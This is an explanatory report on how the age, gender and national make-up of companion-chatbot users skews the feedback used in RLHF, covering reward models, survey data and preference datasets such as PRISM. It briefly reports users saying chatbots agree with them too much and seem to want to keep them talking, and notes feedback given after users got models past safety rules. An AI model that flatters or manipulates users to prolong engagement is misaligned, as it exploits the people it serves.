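# How skewed user bases of companion products shape the feedback models learn from

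## How feedback from companion users reaches a model

Companion products are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Some companies build and advertise them for that purpose. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) records that Replika's tagline is "The AI companion who cares", that Character.AI offers millions of user-created characters, and that Chai is billed as a "Social AI platform". Users can often choose a companion's background, persona, avatar and voice. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes an app, Nika AI, whose companion writes a journal entry about a conversation and its supposed feelings about it once the conversation passes fifty exchanges.

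People also turn to general-purpose chatbots for companionship. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, leaves out ChatGPT because companionship is only one of its many uses. Yet in the Reddit community that *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examined, ChatGPT was the companion in 36.7% of cases and Replika in 1.6%. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by capability, as one that gives human-like responses, can meet "a user's social needs" and can keep up a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots and video-game characters that can talk only about the game.

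Developers can train later versions of a chatbot on the reactions of its current users. The people who react most then have the most influence on how the chatbot talks to everyone. The feedback is skewed if the make-up of this group differs from that of a stated comparison population. For example, if two-thirds of an app's raters are men, the ratings are skewed relative to the general public, but not relative to the app's subscribers if two-thirds of them are also men.

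### From a reaction to a score

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it is poor at conversation. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a model at this stage completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with stray web text about executive orders and gambling law.

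Developers usually correct this in three steps. They train the model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and then adjust the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Lambert's account, the preference stage mostly affects style, such as how warm, long or blunt a reply is. Style matters more for a companion than for a coding tool because it is most of what a companion product offers.

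Suppose a user of a companion app writes that her sister has forgotten her birthday again. The chatbot answers that this sounds lonely and asks whether she wants to talk about it. She might press a thumbs-up button, or the app might ask her to choose between that reply and one suggesting that she tell her sister how she feels. A thumbs-up and a choice between replies are both explicit feedback, a judgement that the user gives on purpose. She might instead keep chatting for forty minutes, or tap the button that asks for a new reply. A developer can treat that behaviour as a judgement too, which makes it implicit feedback. In each case the company can log the conversation up to that point, the reply and the reaction.

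Explicit feedback is clear but scarce. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 Google developers using an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to roughly 200 of about 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. Automated analysis of their messages found praise or annoyance in about 8%. The 0.6% figure can't be applied directly to companion apps, whose users are not trying to finish a piece of work, but it gives an idea of how little of a conversation people rate.

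Implicit feedback is plentiful, and hard to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, put the difficulty in one line of algebra, with copying a reply as the example:

Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user liked the reply and 0 if not. T is 1 if the user is in a position to act on it and 0 if not. The log holds only Y, which is 1 when both Y* and T are 1, and 0 otherwise. A zero may therefore come from someone who disliked the reply, or from someone who liked it but had no reason to copy it. The chance of copying also depends on the type of reply. People copy a good factual answer into their notes, but they rarely copy a line of conversation, even one they enjoyed. A reward model that treats every uncopied reply as a failure will therefore score good conversation too low.

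Other traces have problems too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looked for approval and complaint in users' follow-up messages and found them common but noisy as a training signal. Some of the approval came after a user had got the model past its safety rules. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and webcam gaze from 59 paid workers. Adding these traces raised a reward model's accuracy from 55%, barely above chance, to 64%.

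A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a reply in its context. To train it on choices between two replies, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry formula. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

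The chance that a user prefers reply A to reply B is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of A's score, divided by the sum of e raised to the power of each reply's score. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%.

Suppose the user with the forgetful sister chose the sympathetic reply, but the reward model had scored it one point below the advice. Under the formula, her choice had a 27% chance. Training then adjusts the reward model so that sympathy scores a little higher in this context and advice a little lower, and it does the same for the other choices in the log. If the log only has reactions to single replies, developers can train the reward model to predict the probability of a reaction, such as a thumbs-up or another message.

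The formula has no term for who made each choice, so a hundred choices by one user count as much as one choice each by a hundred users, unless the developer adjusts for this.

### What the score does to the next reply

Once trained, the reward model can score replies that no user has seen. One use is best-of-N sampling, which picks the best-scoring reply from several candidates. When another user mentions a forgotten birthday, the chatbot drafts, say, four replies, the reward model scores them, and the app sends the one with the highest score. This changes what users see but leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, as Lambert stresses, so a developer who switches the reward model off gets the old behaviour back.

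The other use changes the chatbot itself. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot generates replies, the replies are scored, and training adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting version. A simpler variant, rejection sampling, trains the chatbot to imitate the highest-scoring replies from best-of-N selection. After either procedure, the raters' preferences influence the model's replies to everyone, including people who have never given feedback.

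### Four points at which skew enters

An app that advertises a girlfriend will draw people who want one. Its logs contain no data from people who never install it, and no amount of data from its users will show what those people would have liked.

Users who dislike a companion's manner can leave, and then they stop giving ratings. Nam and colleagues found weak evidence of a similar pattern at Google, where developers who did not return to a coding assistant in a second four-week period had written somewhat more negative messages in the previous four weeks. The correlation was only 0.15, and it does not show that annoyance made them leave. The company behind a companion can record a departure as feedback, but it gets only one such record when a user leaves, whereas a user who stays can give feedback every day.

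Studies have measured large imbalances in who sends the most messages. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, analysed more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations and found that more than a third involved fiction, including role-play and erotica. Heavy users dominated these conversations, and some asked for variations on the same story for months. A developer who counted conversations rather than people could easily overestimate how many users want fiction. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found the same pattern for emotional conversation, even within a group of heavy users. Most showed signs of it rarely or almost never, while a small number showed them in at least half of their conversations.

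There is less evidence from companion apps. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 47 donated Replika conversations in *When Chatbots Accommodate*. The median length was 30 turns and the mean was 564, so a few very long conversations supplied most of the text. People who donate their chats are not a random sample, so these figures can't be generalized to all Replika users. They do show that counting turns can give a very different picture of usage from counting people.

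In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic-led study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used about 564,000 rated interactions with the company's chatbot Claude, and 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. They warn that people who give ratings are "a self-selected subset", and that very good and very bad conversations may be rated more often than ordinary ones. Over the period they covered, the share of rated conversations about software development fell. They could not tell how much of this was due to changes in how people used Claude and how much to changes in which conversations they rated.

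The kind of feedback also matters. Most of Claude's thumbs ratings were positive, while the comments Google's developers typed to their coding assistant were negative by about seven to one. The products and users differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but a model developer who switches to another kind of feedback may also change whose opinions the model learns from.

These imbalances multiply. Suppose a hypothetical app signs up 1,000 people, half looking for romance and half for casual chat. For simplicity, this example counts only the ratings they give in their second month.

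| | Romance | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | 500 | 500 |
| Still active after a month | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) |
| Replies received in the second month | 120,000 (600 each) | 20,000 (200 each) |
| Ratings given | 1,200 (1% of replies) | 100 (0.5% of replies) |

Users in the romance group are twice as likely to stay as the other users, receive three times as many replies each and are twice as likely to rate a reply. None of these gaps would look alarming on a company's dashboard, but together they turn an even split of sign-ups into a twelve-to-one split of ratings, with 92% coming from the romance group.

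If the developer replaced ratings with implicit feedback, scoring every reply by whether the user kept chatting, differences in willingness to rate would no longer skew the data. But the groups would still differ in how long users stay and how much they chat, so the romance group would still supply six data points for every one from the casual group.

### When skew matters

Skewed ratings do harm only if the groups of users want different replies and training doesn't correct the imbalance.

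If romance seekers and casual chatters like the sympathetic answer about the birthday equally often, it doesn't matter who supplied the ratings. But suppose 80% of romance seekers prefer sympathy and 80% of casual chatters prefer advice. With equal numbers of ratings from each group, the two answers would tie. With twelve ratings from romance seekers for every one from casual chatters, sympathy would win by about three to one. The concern applies only where the groups' preferences differ, and they surely share many, such as a dislike of replies that forget what the user said a minute ago.

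To correct the imbalance, a developer could count each rating from the casual group twelve times. The developer would need a record of who belongs to which group, which is missing if users were never asked why they came. The developer would also need to define a target population, the people whose preferences the training is meant to represent. A company that wants to please its heaviest users may regard twelve to one as about right. Wang and colleagues propose a statistical correction for the fact that some replies provoke more reactions than others, but it does not balance one group of people against another.

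It is hard to say how often the second condition holds, because companies differ in how much they train on user feedback. According to Lambert, some use the choices people make in their apps to train the next model, while others use them only to compare existing models. Professional workforces produce the preference datasets behind the most popular language models, and developers now add a good deal of feedback from other AI systems. If a product relies mainly on those sources, its users' ratings may have little effect on its model.

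Many companies do not disclose which of these they do. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, complained that developers had rarely released reward models or tested them rigorously, so outsiders could not examine whose values had shaped them. Three years later, Chu and colleagues still found that platforms seldom disclose what their training rewards. They used transcripts to estimate how Replika, Character.AI and a GPT-4.1 chatbot tend to respond to distressed users, but they note that transcripts cannot show what objective a company trained for. California's new law will not help much, because the annual reports that operators of companion chatbots must send the state from July 2027 cover only crisis referrals and the handling of suicidal ideation.

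## Who uses companion products and what they want from them

Surveys are the best public evidence on how companion users differ from everyone else, but their totals vary widely. In polls from the first half of 2026, the share of American adults who had used AI as a companion was 4%, 27% or 35%, depending on what the pollsters asked. Results are more consistent on who the users are, among the polls that recorded age and gender. Most users are under 50, and about as many are men as women, though men and women differ in what they want.

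### How many people use them

The most detailed figures come from Elon University and the polling firm YouGov. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports on YouGov's interviews with 4,268 American adults who use the internet, held from 18 to 22 May 2026. YouGov cut this to a sample of 4,031 that resembled the adult population in gender, age, race and education. It classed 27% of them as companion users, including 30% of the men and 24% of the women. The share varied more by age. It was 36% among people aged 18 to 29, 38% among those 30 to 49, 17% among those 50 to 64 and 14% among those 65 and over.

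Few of these people have an AI girlfriend or boyfriend. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's illustrated report on the same survey, defines a companion user as someone who uses chatbots at least occasionally and has used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes. These include romantic chat and company when lonely, but also advice on personal matters and simple amusement. Someone who uses ChatGPT only a few times a year would qualify if they had asked it for a funny poem in those six months.

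Two-thirds of the group chose amusement, but the published tables do not show how many chose only that. At least 38% went beyond amusement, because that many asked for personal advice. The share of adult internet users who did so is therefore between 10% and 27%. Most of the group used general chatbots. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 54% and Google's Gemini for 27%, while Character.AI, the only specialised companion product on YouGov's list, was the main one for 1%.

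The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, asked more narrowly whether people ever used chatbots for companionship. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. In Pew's chapter *The gender gap in AI*, 4% of men and 4% of women said they used chatbots for companionship, while 8% of men and 11% of women said they used them for emotional support or advice. Park's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026), an October reissue of that chapter, uses the same February interviews, so it does not show any later change.

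Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* found the same steep decline with age. Among adults under 30, 7% used chatbots for companionship, as did 6% of those aged 30 to 49, 2% of those aged 50 to 64 and 1% of older people. Use for emotional support fell from 20% in the youngest group to 2% in the oldest.

Pew's 4% and Elon's 27% are compatible. In the Elon survey, 20% of companion users had turned to AI for company when lonely, or about 5% of all adult internet users. It also found that 32% of them had discussed their feelings with AI, or about 9% of adult internet users, compared with Pew's 10% for emotional support. The close match is partly luck, because the surveys differ in their wording and the periods they cover. Still, it suggests that Elon's total is high because its category is broad.

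*Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), by the polling firm Verasight, found that 35% of 1,000 US adults surveyed on 11 May 2026 had ever used "AI companion apps": 10% once, 17% several times and 8% frequently. But in the Elon survey a week later, only 8% of companion users had used Character.AI in the past six months, and 2% had used a chatbot that was not on the list. Together, these groups make up no more than about 3% of adult internet users. Some of Verasight's respondents may have tried an app years ago, but that is unlikely to account for a gap this large. The published question doesn't name any products, and many people probably counted ChatGPT as a companion app.

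For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 and found that 20.2% had used an AI companion at least once. They give Replika and Character.AI as examples, so the figure should be closer to a count of specialised products. But they recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research, and they warn that its members are probably more comfortable online than the general public. About 93% of the sample had used a chatbot, whereas a 2026 Ipsos poll for the BBC found that 58% of the UK public had. If the sample overstates companion use to the same degree, the true figure would be about 13%. This adjustment is rough, because the sample may overstate companion use more than chatbot use.

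The number of people who keep using a companion matters more for feedback than the number who have ever tried one. Of the British respondents who had used one, 31% had done so only once or twice, and 44% used one at least weekly. That makes weekly users about 9% of the whole sample, close to Verasight's 8% for frequent users, though both samples were recruited at least partly online.

These surveys covered only adults. The polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported in November that 33% of them used AI as a companion. Gault also describes this group as having an AI companion, which suggests something more lasting than using AI as one. The group reported more loneliness than other young people, but Gallup's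 researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or using AI had made them lonelier.

Ratings also differed by nationality. Almost half of the young Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of the young Poles who had one. These ratings describe whole relationships, not single replies, but if in-app ratings differ as much between countries, a change in where a product's users live could alter its feedback even if their ages and genders stayed the same.

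### What they want

The Elon survey is the most useful source on motives because it asked the same people about all seven purposes. The table gives the percentage of companion users in each group who had used AI for each purpose in the past six months. Daily users are those who use chatbots every day, for any reason.

| Purpose | All | Men | Women | 18–44 | 45+ | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
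| Entertainment | 66 | 73 | 58 | 64 | 72 | 66 |
| Personal advice | 38 | 35 | 42 | 43 | 30 | 51 |
| Discussing feelings | 32 | 28 | 37 | 37 | 23 | 44 |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29 | 28 | 30 | 33 | 20 | 43 |
| Company when lonely | 20 | 23 | 17 | 24 | 13 | 29 |
| Role-playing scenarios | 17 | 21 | 12 | 19 | 13 | 26 |
| Romantic chat | 9 | 11 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 13 |

Men made up 54% of the companion users, only slightly more than their share of the adult population, but the balance varied considerably by purpose. Based on that share and the figures in the table, men were about 68% of those who had used AI for romantic chat and 67% of those who had role-played, but only 47% of those who had discussed their feelings. A developer could therefore see nothing unusual in a product's overall gender balance even if its model were learning to flirt mostly from men and to console mostly from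 women.

The figures for romance are based on only about 90 people. The gap between men and women is five percentage points, give or take four, according to a rough calculation from the survey's overall margin of error. The gaps for entertainment and role-play are more reliable, but those for loneliness and personal advice could be due to chance.

Enock and Margetts found similar differences among people in Britain who use chatbots at least weekly. With age, education and political views held constant, men's odds of using chatbots for role-play and character-based chat were 1.51 times those of other respondents. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so if 12% of other respondents role-played, about 17% of men would. For personal and emotional support, men's odds were 0.68 times as high. They detected no gender difference in the use of chatbots for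 deep conversations about subjects such as religion or music.

American surveys conflict on whether men are more likely than women to turn to AI for company. Elon's figures imply that about 7% of male internet users and 4% of female internet users had done so when lonely, whereas Pew found no difference between men and women in using AI for companionship. The questions differed, and men may find it easier to admit to one of "companionship" and "when I'm feeling lonely" than to the other. Until researchers ask the same people both questions, it would be unwise to conclude that male users are lonelier than female users.

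Age had a more consistent effect. In the Elon survey, companion users under 45 were more likely than older ones to report each purpose except entertainment. In the British data, the odds of role-play fell by 23% with each additional ten years of age, which would leave a 55-year-old with less than half the odds of a 25-year-old. Few older people use companions, and those who do are less likely to have the personal conversations in which a companion's manner matters most.

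The last column of the table is the most relevant to feedback. Daily chatbot users made up 36% of companion users, but just over half of those who had used romantic chat and just over half of those who had turned to AI when lonely. Among daily users, 29% said AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, compared with 10% of people who used chatbots a few times a week or a few times a month. Rainie and Husser's tables do not show how much of the daily use was romantic or consoling. But if ratings rise with use, as in the hypothetical app of the previous section, people looking for affection would account for a larger share of the feedback than of the users.

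It is hard to measure how many companion users consider AI a friend, because their answers depend on how the question is worded. When YouGov asked them whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes, 53% said no and 15% said it was more complicated. When it asked the same people to choose a description of their relationship with AI, 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" and 45% chose "just a tool".

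Attachment was also uneven. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 24% would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, and 36% would not miss it at all. Only 11% would rather have a conversation with AI than with friends or family. Among the same users, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes seemed to want to keep them talking. Some people who give an agreeable reply a thumbs-up may therefore prefer, on reflection, a less agreeable chatbot.

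It is easy to miscount how many people use chatbots for fiction. YouGov asked about role-playing "various scenarios they might face", which fits practising for a job interview better than fictional role-play. The British survey asked more clearly about companions with particular personalities and acting out fictional scenarios, and found that 14% of weekly chatbot users did this at least occasionally. The share of conversations involving fiction can be much larger, as it was in the ChatGPT logs described earlier.

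People who tried a companion once or twice and then stopped were probably curious more often than committed, though none of the surveys asked about curiosity. This group made up 6% of the British sample, and 10% of Verasight's whole sample had used an app only once. Because these people leave so early, they supply little of the feedback.

### Character.AI, Replika and the general chatbots

Character.AI is the only specialised companion product for which these surveys give figures by gender and age. Pew found that 4% of American men and 2% of women used it. At face value, two-thirds of its adult American users are men, but Pew rounds to whole percentages, so the share could be anywhere from 58% to 75% even before sampling error. Pew lists Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude as products that more men than women use, but not Character.AI. In the Elon sample, about 60% of the roughly 80 Character.AI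 users were men. This evidence supports at most a modest male majority among American adult users.

The users are also young. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 7% of adults under 30 had used Character.AI, compared with 3% of those aged 30 to 49 and 1% of those 50 and older. These figures exclude anyone under 18, which is a serious gap because minors were the main concern when the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into seven companies with companion chatbots, including Character.AI. If girls and boys use Character.AI at different rates, the gender balance of its whole user base could be quite different from that of its adult users.

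Replika's users are even harder to describe. Neither Pew nor YouGov listed the product. Only 2% of the companion users in Elon's sample of 1,000, about 20 people, had used a chatbot outside YouGov's list. Even if all of them had meant Replika, they would be too few to describe its users. Researchers who want to study Replika users have to seek them out, and where they look affects whom they find.

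Forums attract people who care enough about a product to discuss it. Qian notes in *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends* that many members of Replika's Reddit forum report years of use, and that some regard themselves as married to their Replika. A questionnaire posted there would reach very few people who tried the app twice and lost interest, but in the British survey such people were almost a third of everyone who had used a companion. A forum sample would therefore overstate how attached the typical user is, though it might be a fair guide to the people who send the most messages.

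The choice of forum can also determine the gender balance of a study's sample. Qian counted 44,000 members in a Reddit community about AI girlfriends and fewer than 100 in communities about male companions. The second count evidently leaves out the community that *My Boyfriend is AI* examined, which was active enough to support a study. Researchers recruiting from that community would probably report the opposite gender balance from those recruiting from the AI girlfriend community, even if both described their samples accurately.

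Paid panels can reach people who dropped a product as well as those who stayed, but their members spend a lot of time online and are used to trying new services. They may also have an incentive to say they use Replika if that qualifies them for a paid study. A third method is to ask users to donate their chats, as Chu and colleagues did, but the users with the most intimate conversations may be the least willing.

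Surveys of general chatbots have much larger samples. Pew found that 44% of men and 44% of women used ChatGPT, and that use fell from 61% of adults under 30 to 19% of those 65 and over. Some 13% of men and 15% of women used Meta AI, the assistant from the owner of Instagram and WhatsApp. These figures cover use for any purpose, including romance, and count users rather than messages. Men and women were about equally likely to use chatbots at all, but 27% of men and 20% of women used them daily, so men may well send more than half of the messages even where equal numbers of men and women use a chatbot.

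### The United States and China

American companion products seem to attract mostly men, and Chinese ones mostly women. There is more data on the American products. Qian and three colleagues examined the 110 most popular companion platforms worldwide as of April 2025. More than half of the companies were based in the United States and 10% in China. Using figures from the web-analytics company Similarweb, the team found that 70% of visitors to the top 55 platforms were male, as were 80% of visitors aged 18 to 24.

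That 70% is close to the 68% of romantic chatters who were men in the Elon survey. The agreement is encouraging because one figure comes from worldwide website traffic and the other from a poll of Americans. But these figures should not be applied to all companion use, because most people in the Elon survey were using ChatGPT or Gemini for something other than romance, and only a small majority of those people were men.

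There is no comparable count for China. Qian acknowledges that comprehensive user data are limited and relies on market analysts, many of whom believe that the country's companion products mainly serve women. Product managers there often picture their typical customer as a woman of 25 to 35. These people know the business and may well be right, but their beliefs may be based on the products rather than the users.

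According to a market report that Qian cites, 17% of active companion apps in the English-speaking market had "girlfriend" in their names and 4% had "boyfriend". Sex is a large part of what companion products sell. Eight of the ten most-visited platforms offered a free basic version and charged for extras, which commonly included unblurred explicit images, longer conversations and better memory.

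Leading Chinese platforms put male characters on their main screens. Users of MiniMax's Xingye and the Tencent-backed Zhumeng Dao can write plots and side stories as well as a character's personality. Some apps let users chat with several characters at once or receive messages from characters when the app is closed. Xingye also lets users generate and trade picture cards of their characters, an idea borrowed from games in which players pay to draw a random card. On Duxiang, companions post updates to a simulated social network and comment on one another's posts.

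A character's gender is an uncertain guide to the user's gender. In the Elon survey, 16% of companion users had given their chatbot a gender. Among the women who had, 67% made it female and 27% male, while the men split almost evenly. The numbers are small and most of these people were not looking for romance, but they show that having mostly male characters does not prove that a product's users are women.

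Comparing the two countries cannot show that American and Chinese companion models differ because men rated the American ones and women rated the Chinese ones, and Qian does not claim that it does. Most of the differences are in design and marketing, such as an app's name, its prices or the inclusion of a card game. Training on ratings can make a chatbot's replies more flirtatious or more patient, but it does not determine those features.

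Much of the Chinese audience also existed before the chatbots. Otome games, romance stories in which a female player gets to know several male characters, began in Japan and already had a following in China. Qian links demand for these games and for AI boyfriends to falling marriage rates, the growing number of educated single women in cities, and some women's resistance to traditional family roles. Developers who knew this market could have built for women from the start, before they had any ratings to learn from.

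The law also differs. China bans pornography, so Chinese companies cannot openly sell the explicit content on which many Western products depend. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of Zhumeng Dao over sexually suggestive conversations involving minors. A reader commenting on Qian's article suggested that the law alone might explain the difference between the markets. If men everywhere are the main customers for sexual companions, banning such products would leave a market of mostly women, even if Chinese and American women wanted the same things. Qian thinks supply and demand shape each other, since people can only choose among the products on offer.

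A better test would follow one product over time. MiniMax offers Xingye in China and a sister app, Talkie, abroad. If the company started both with the same model, trained each on its own users' ratings and published how the replies changed, outsiders could begin to separate the effect of feedback from that of the original design. They would still have to allow for the different rules and languages. MiniMax would also have to show that it trains on ratings, since the comparison of the two markets doesn't establish that any of these companies does.

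### The evidence by product

The table below collects the figures on gender and age. Most rows describe people who have used a product at least once or for any purpose, so they may differ from people who use it as a companion every day.

| Product or use | Population and date | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social or personal use of any chatbot (Rainie and Husser) | US adult internet users, May 2026 | 30% of men, 24% of women | 36% at 18–29, 38% at 30–49, 17% at 50–64, 14% at 65+ |
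| Chatbots for companionship (Pew Research Center) | US adults, February 2026 | 4% of men, 4% of women | 7% at 18–29, falling to 1% at 65+ |
| ChatGPT, all purposes (Pew Research Center) | US adults, February 2026 | 44% of men, 44% of women | 61% at 18–29, falling to 19% at 65+ |
| Meta AI, all purposes (Pew Research Center) | US adults, February 2026 | 13% of men, 15% of women | 14% at 18–29, 17% at 30–49, 10% at 65+ |
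| Character.AI (Pew Research Center) | US adults, February 2026 | 4% of men, 2% of women | 7% at 18–29, 3% at 30–49, 1% above |
| Any companion app (Verasight) | US adults, May 2026 | No breakdown; 35% overall | No breakdown |
| Any AI companion (Enock and Margetts) | UK adults on a paid panel, December 2025 | No breakdown; 20.2% overall | No breakdown |
| AI as a companion (Gault) | Ages 15–22 in 16 countries, reported November 2026 | No breakdown; 33% overall | 15–22 only |
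| Top 55 companion platforms (Qian) | Worldwide web visitors, April 2025 | 70% male | Largest group 18–24 |
| Chinese companion apps (Qian) | Analysts' and managers' beliefs, 2025 | Mostly women | Typically 25–35 |
| Replika, Chai | None of these surveys | No figure | No figure |

No public source gives the demographics of the raters for any product in the table. User demographics are not a substitute, because some groups may rate more replies than others. If 54% of a product's users were men and each man rated twice as many replies as each woman, men would supply 70% of the ratings. If each woman rated twice as many as each man, men would supply 37%. The same user base could therefore produce feedback mostly from men or mostly from women, and only the company's own records would show which.

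## Whether different groups rate the same replies differently

The forgotten-birthday example assumed that 80% of romance seekers prefer sympathy and 80% of casual chatters prefer advice. Real groups may differ much less. Several research teams have collected ratings along with the raters' age, gender, ethnicity or politics, and found modest differences between groups and much larger ones between individuals. None had different groups rate the same romantic replies.

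### The PRISM dataset

The best starting point is PRISM, a collection of ratings that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they used the paid panel Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to mirror the UK and US populations. All spoke English, and as a group they were whiter, more Western and more educated than the world's population.

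Each participant filled in a questionnaire and then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The best-rated model then continued the conversation. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

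The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because almost any of the top ten models could come first in a randomly drawn panel of 100 people.

The team also simulated a developer who lets 100 people choose a model for everyone. Panels of American men tended to choose models that Americans as a whole rated lower than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of white Americans did slightly better than representative panels for the population overall, but worse for people who were not white. No model pleased everyone, and even the most popular one among Americans had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others.

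Participants chose their own subjects, so they seldom rated the same reply. The team found 40 cases in which two or more people had sent the same message and received the same answer, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average. Eight people who said hello and got the same one-line offer of help gave it scores from 21 to 100. When one person rated identical replies, usually side by side, the average gap was only 6 points, so an imprecise slider cannot explain most of the difference between people. These cases show that individuals disagree, but many are greetings and there are too few to compare groups.

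### Preferences, topics and rating habits

Suppose women give a chatbot's replies an average score of 72 and men give them 68. Women and men may prefer different replies to the same message, but these averages can also arise when their preferences are the same.

Two groups can have different average ratings even if they would rate the same reply identically, because they may talk about different things. Suppose everyone scores replies about feelings at 80 and replies about trivia at 60. If women spend 60% of their conversations on feelings and men 40%, with the rest on trivia, women's ratings will average 72 and men's 68.

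Topics affect ratings. In PRISM, the model Zephyr did well in controversial conversations and poorly in open ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide cleaner evidence in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned British adults to discuss either emotional matters or public policy with a chatbot. In the first session, people in the emotional conversations found the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable on a 100-point scale. Because the assignment was random, the topic must have caused the difference.

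Groups also bring different topics to chatbots, as Enock and Margetts found for emotional support and role-play. In PRISM, though, a person's background predicted little about which topics they raised. Gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion, together with the type of conversation, explained an average of 3% of the variation in whether someone raised a given topic. The highest figure was 11%, for managing relationships, the topic closest to companion use.

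People can also use the rating scale differently. One user might give the sympathetic reply about the birthday 90 and the advice 80, while a stricter user gives them 50 and 40. Both would pick the sympathetic reply if the app asked them to choose. But if the app offers only a thumbs-up and the stricter user saves it for exceptional replies, a developer could mistake strictness for dislike. Developers can rescale each person's scores around that person's own average, but someone may give low scores because every available model serves them badly, and rescaling would hide that.

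PRISM could not distinguish strict raters from raters who received worse replies. It found that average scores differed little between demographic groups, and that rescaling the scores did not change how the models ranked. Rating habits are therefore unlikely to explain the shifts in PRISM's rankings, though topics could still explain some of them.

### Larger and newer studies

The largest of the newer studies is *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, researchers at Prolific. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom compared 28 models two at a time. Participants sent their messages to both models at once, then picked a winner or declared a tie. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second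 among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those 55 and over.

Those figures probably overstate how much the generations disagree about replies. Participants again chose their own subjects, so older people may have asked about different things. Many of the lower-ranked models also had almost equal scores, so a small change in opinion could move one several places. Older people also declared slightly more ties, 12.5% against 9.7% for the youngest group. The study did not test gender.

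Researchers can remove the effect of topic by showing everyone the same replies. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, with 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five replies from a pool of 1,761, which a model without safety filters had written in response to prompts related to gender. They rated each reply for toxicity, emotional awareness, helpfulness and two other qualities.

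Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Given the type of regression, this figure almost certainly refers to odds, so if 50% of women scored a reply above some level of toxicity, about 45% of men would. The study found no gender or age difference in ratings of emotional awareness, the quality closest to what a companion offers. Other traits, such as race, mattered more. Again reading the figures as odds, if 50% of white participants rated a reply above some level of emotional awareness, about 59% of Black participants would.

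Disagreement within each gender was much larger than these gaps. Women's agreement with one another about toxicity was 0.38, and so was men's, on a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When Ali and colleagues trained separate models on each gender's ratings, the models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on the study's measure of toxicity than those trained on men's. Keeping every rating, instead of reducing each set to a majority vote, lowered toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference associated with the raters' gender.

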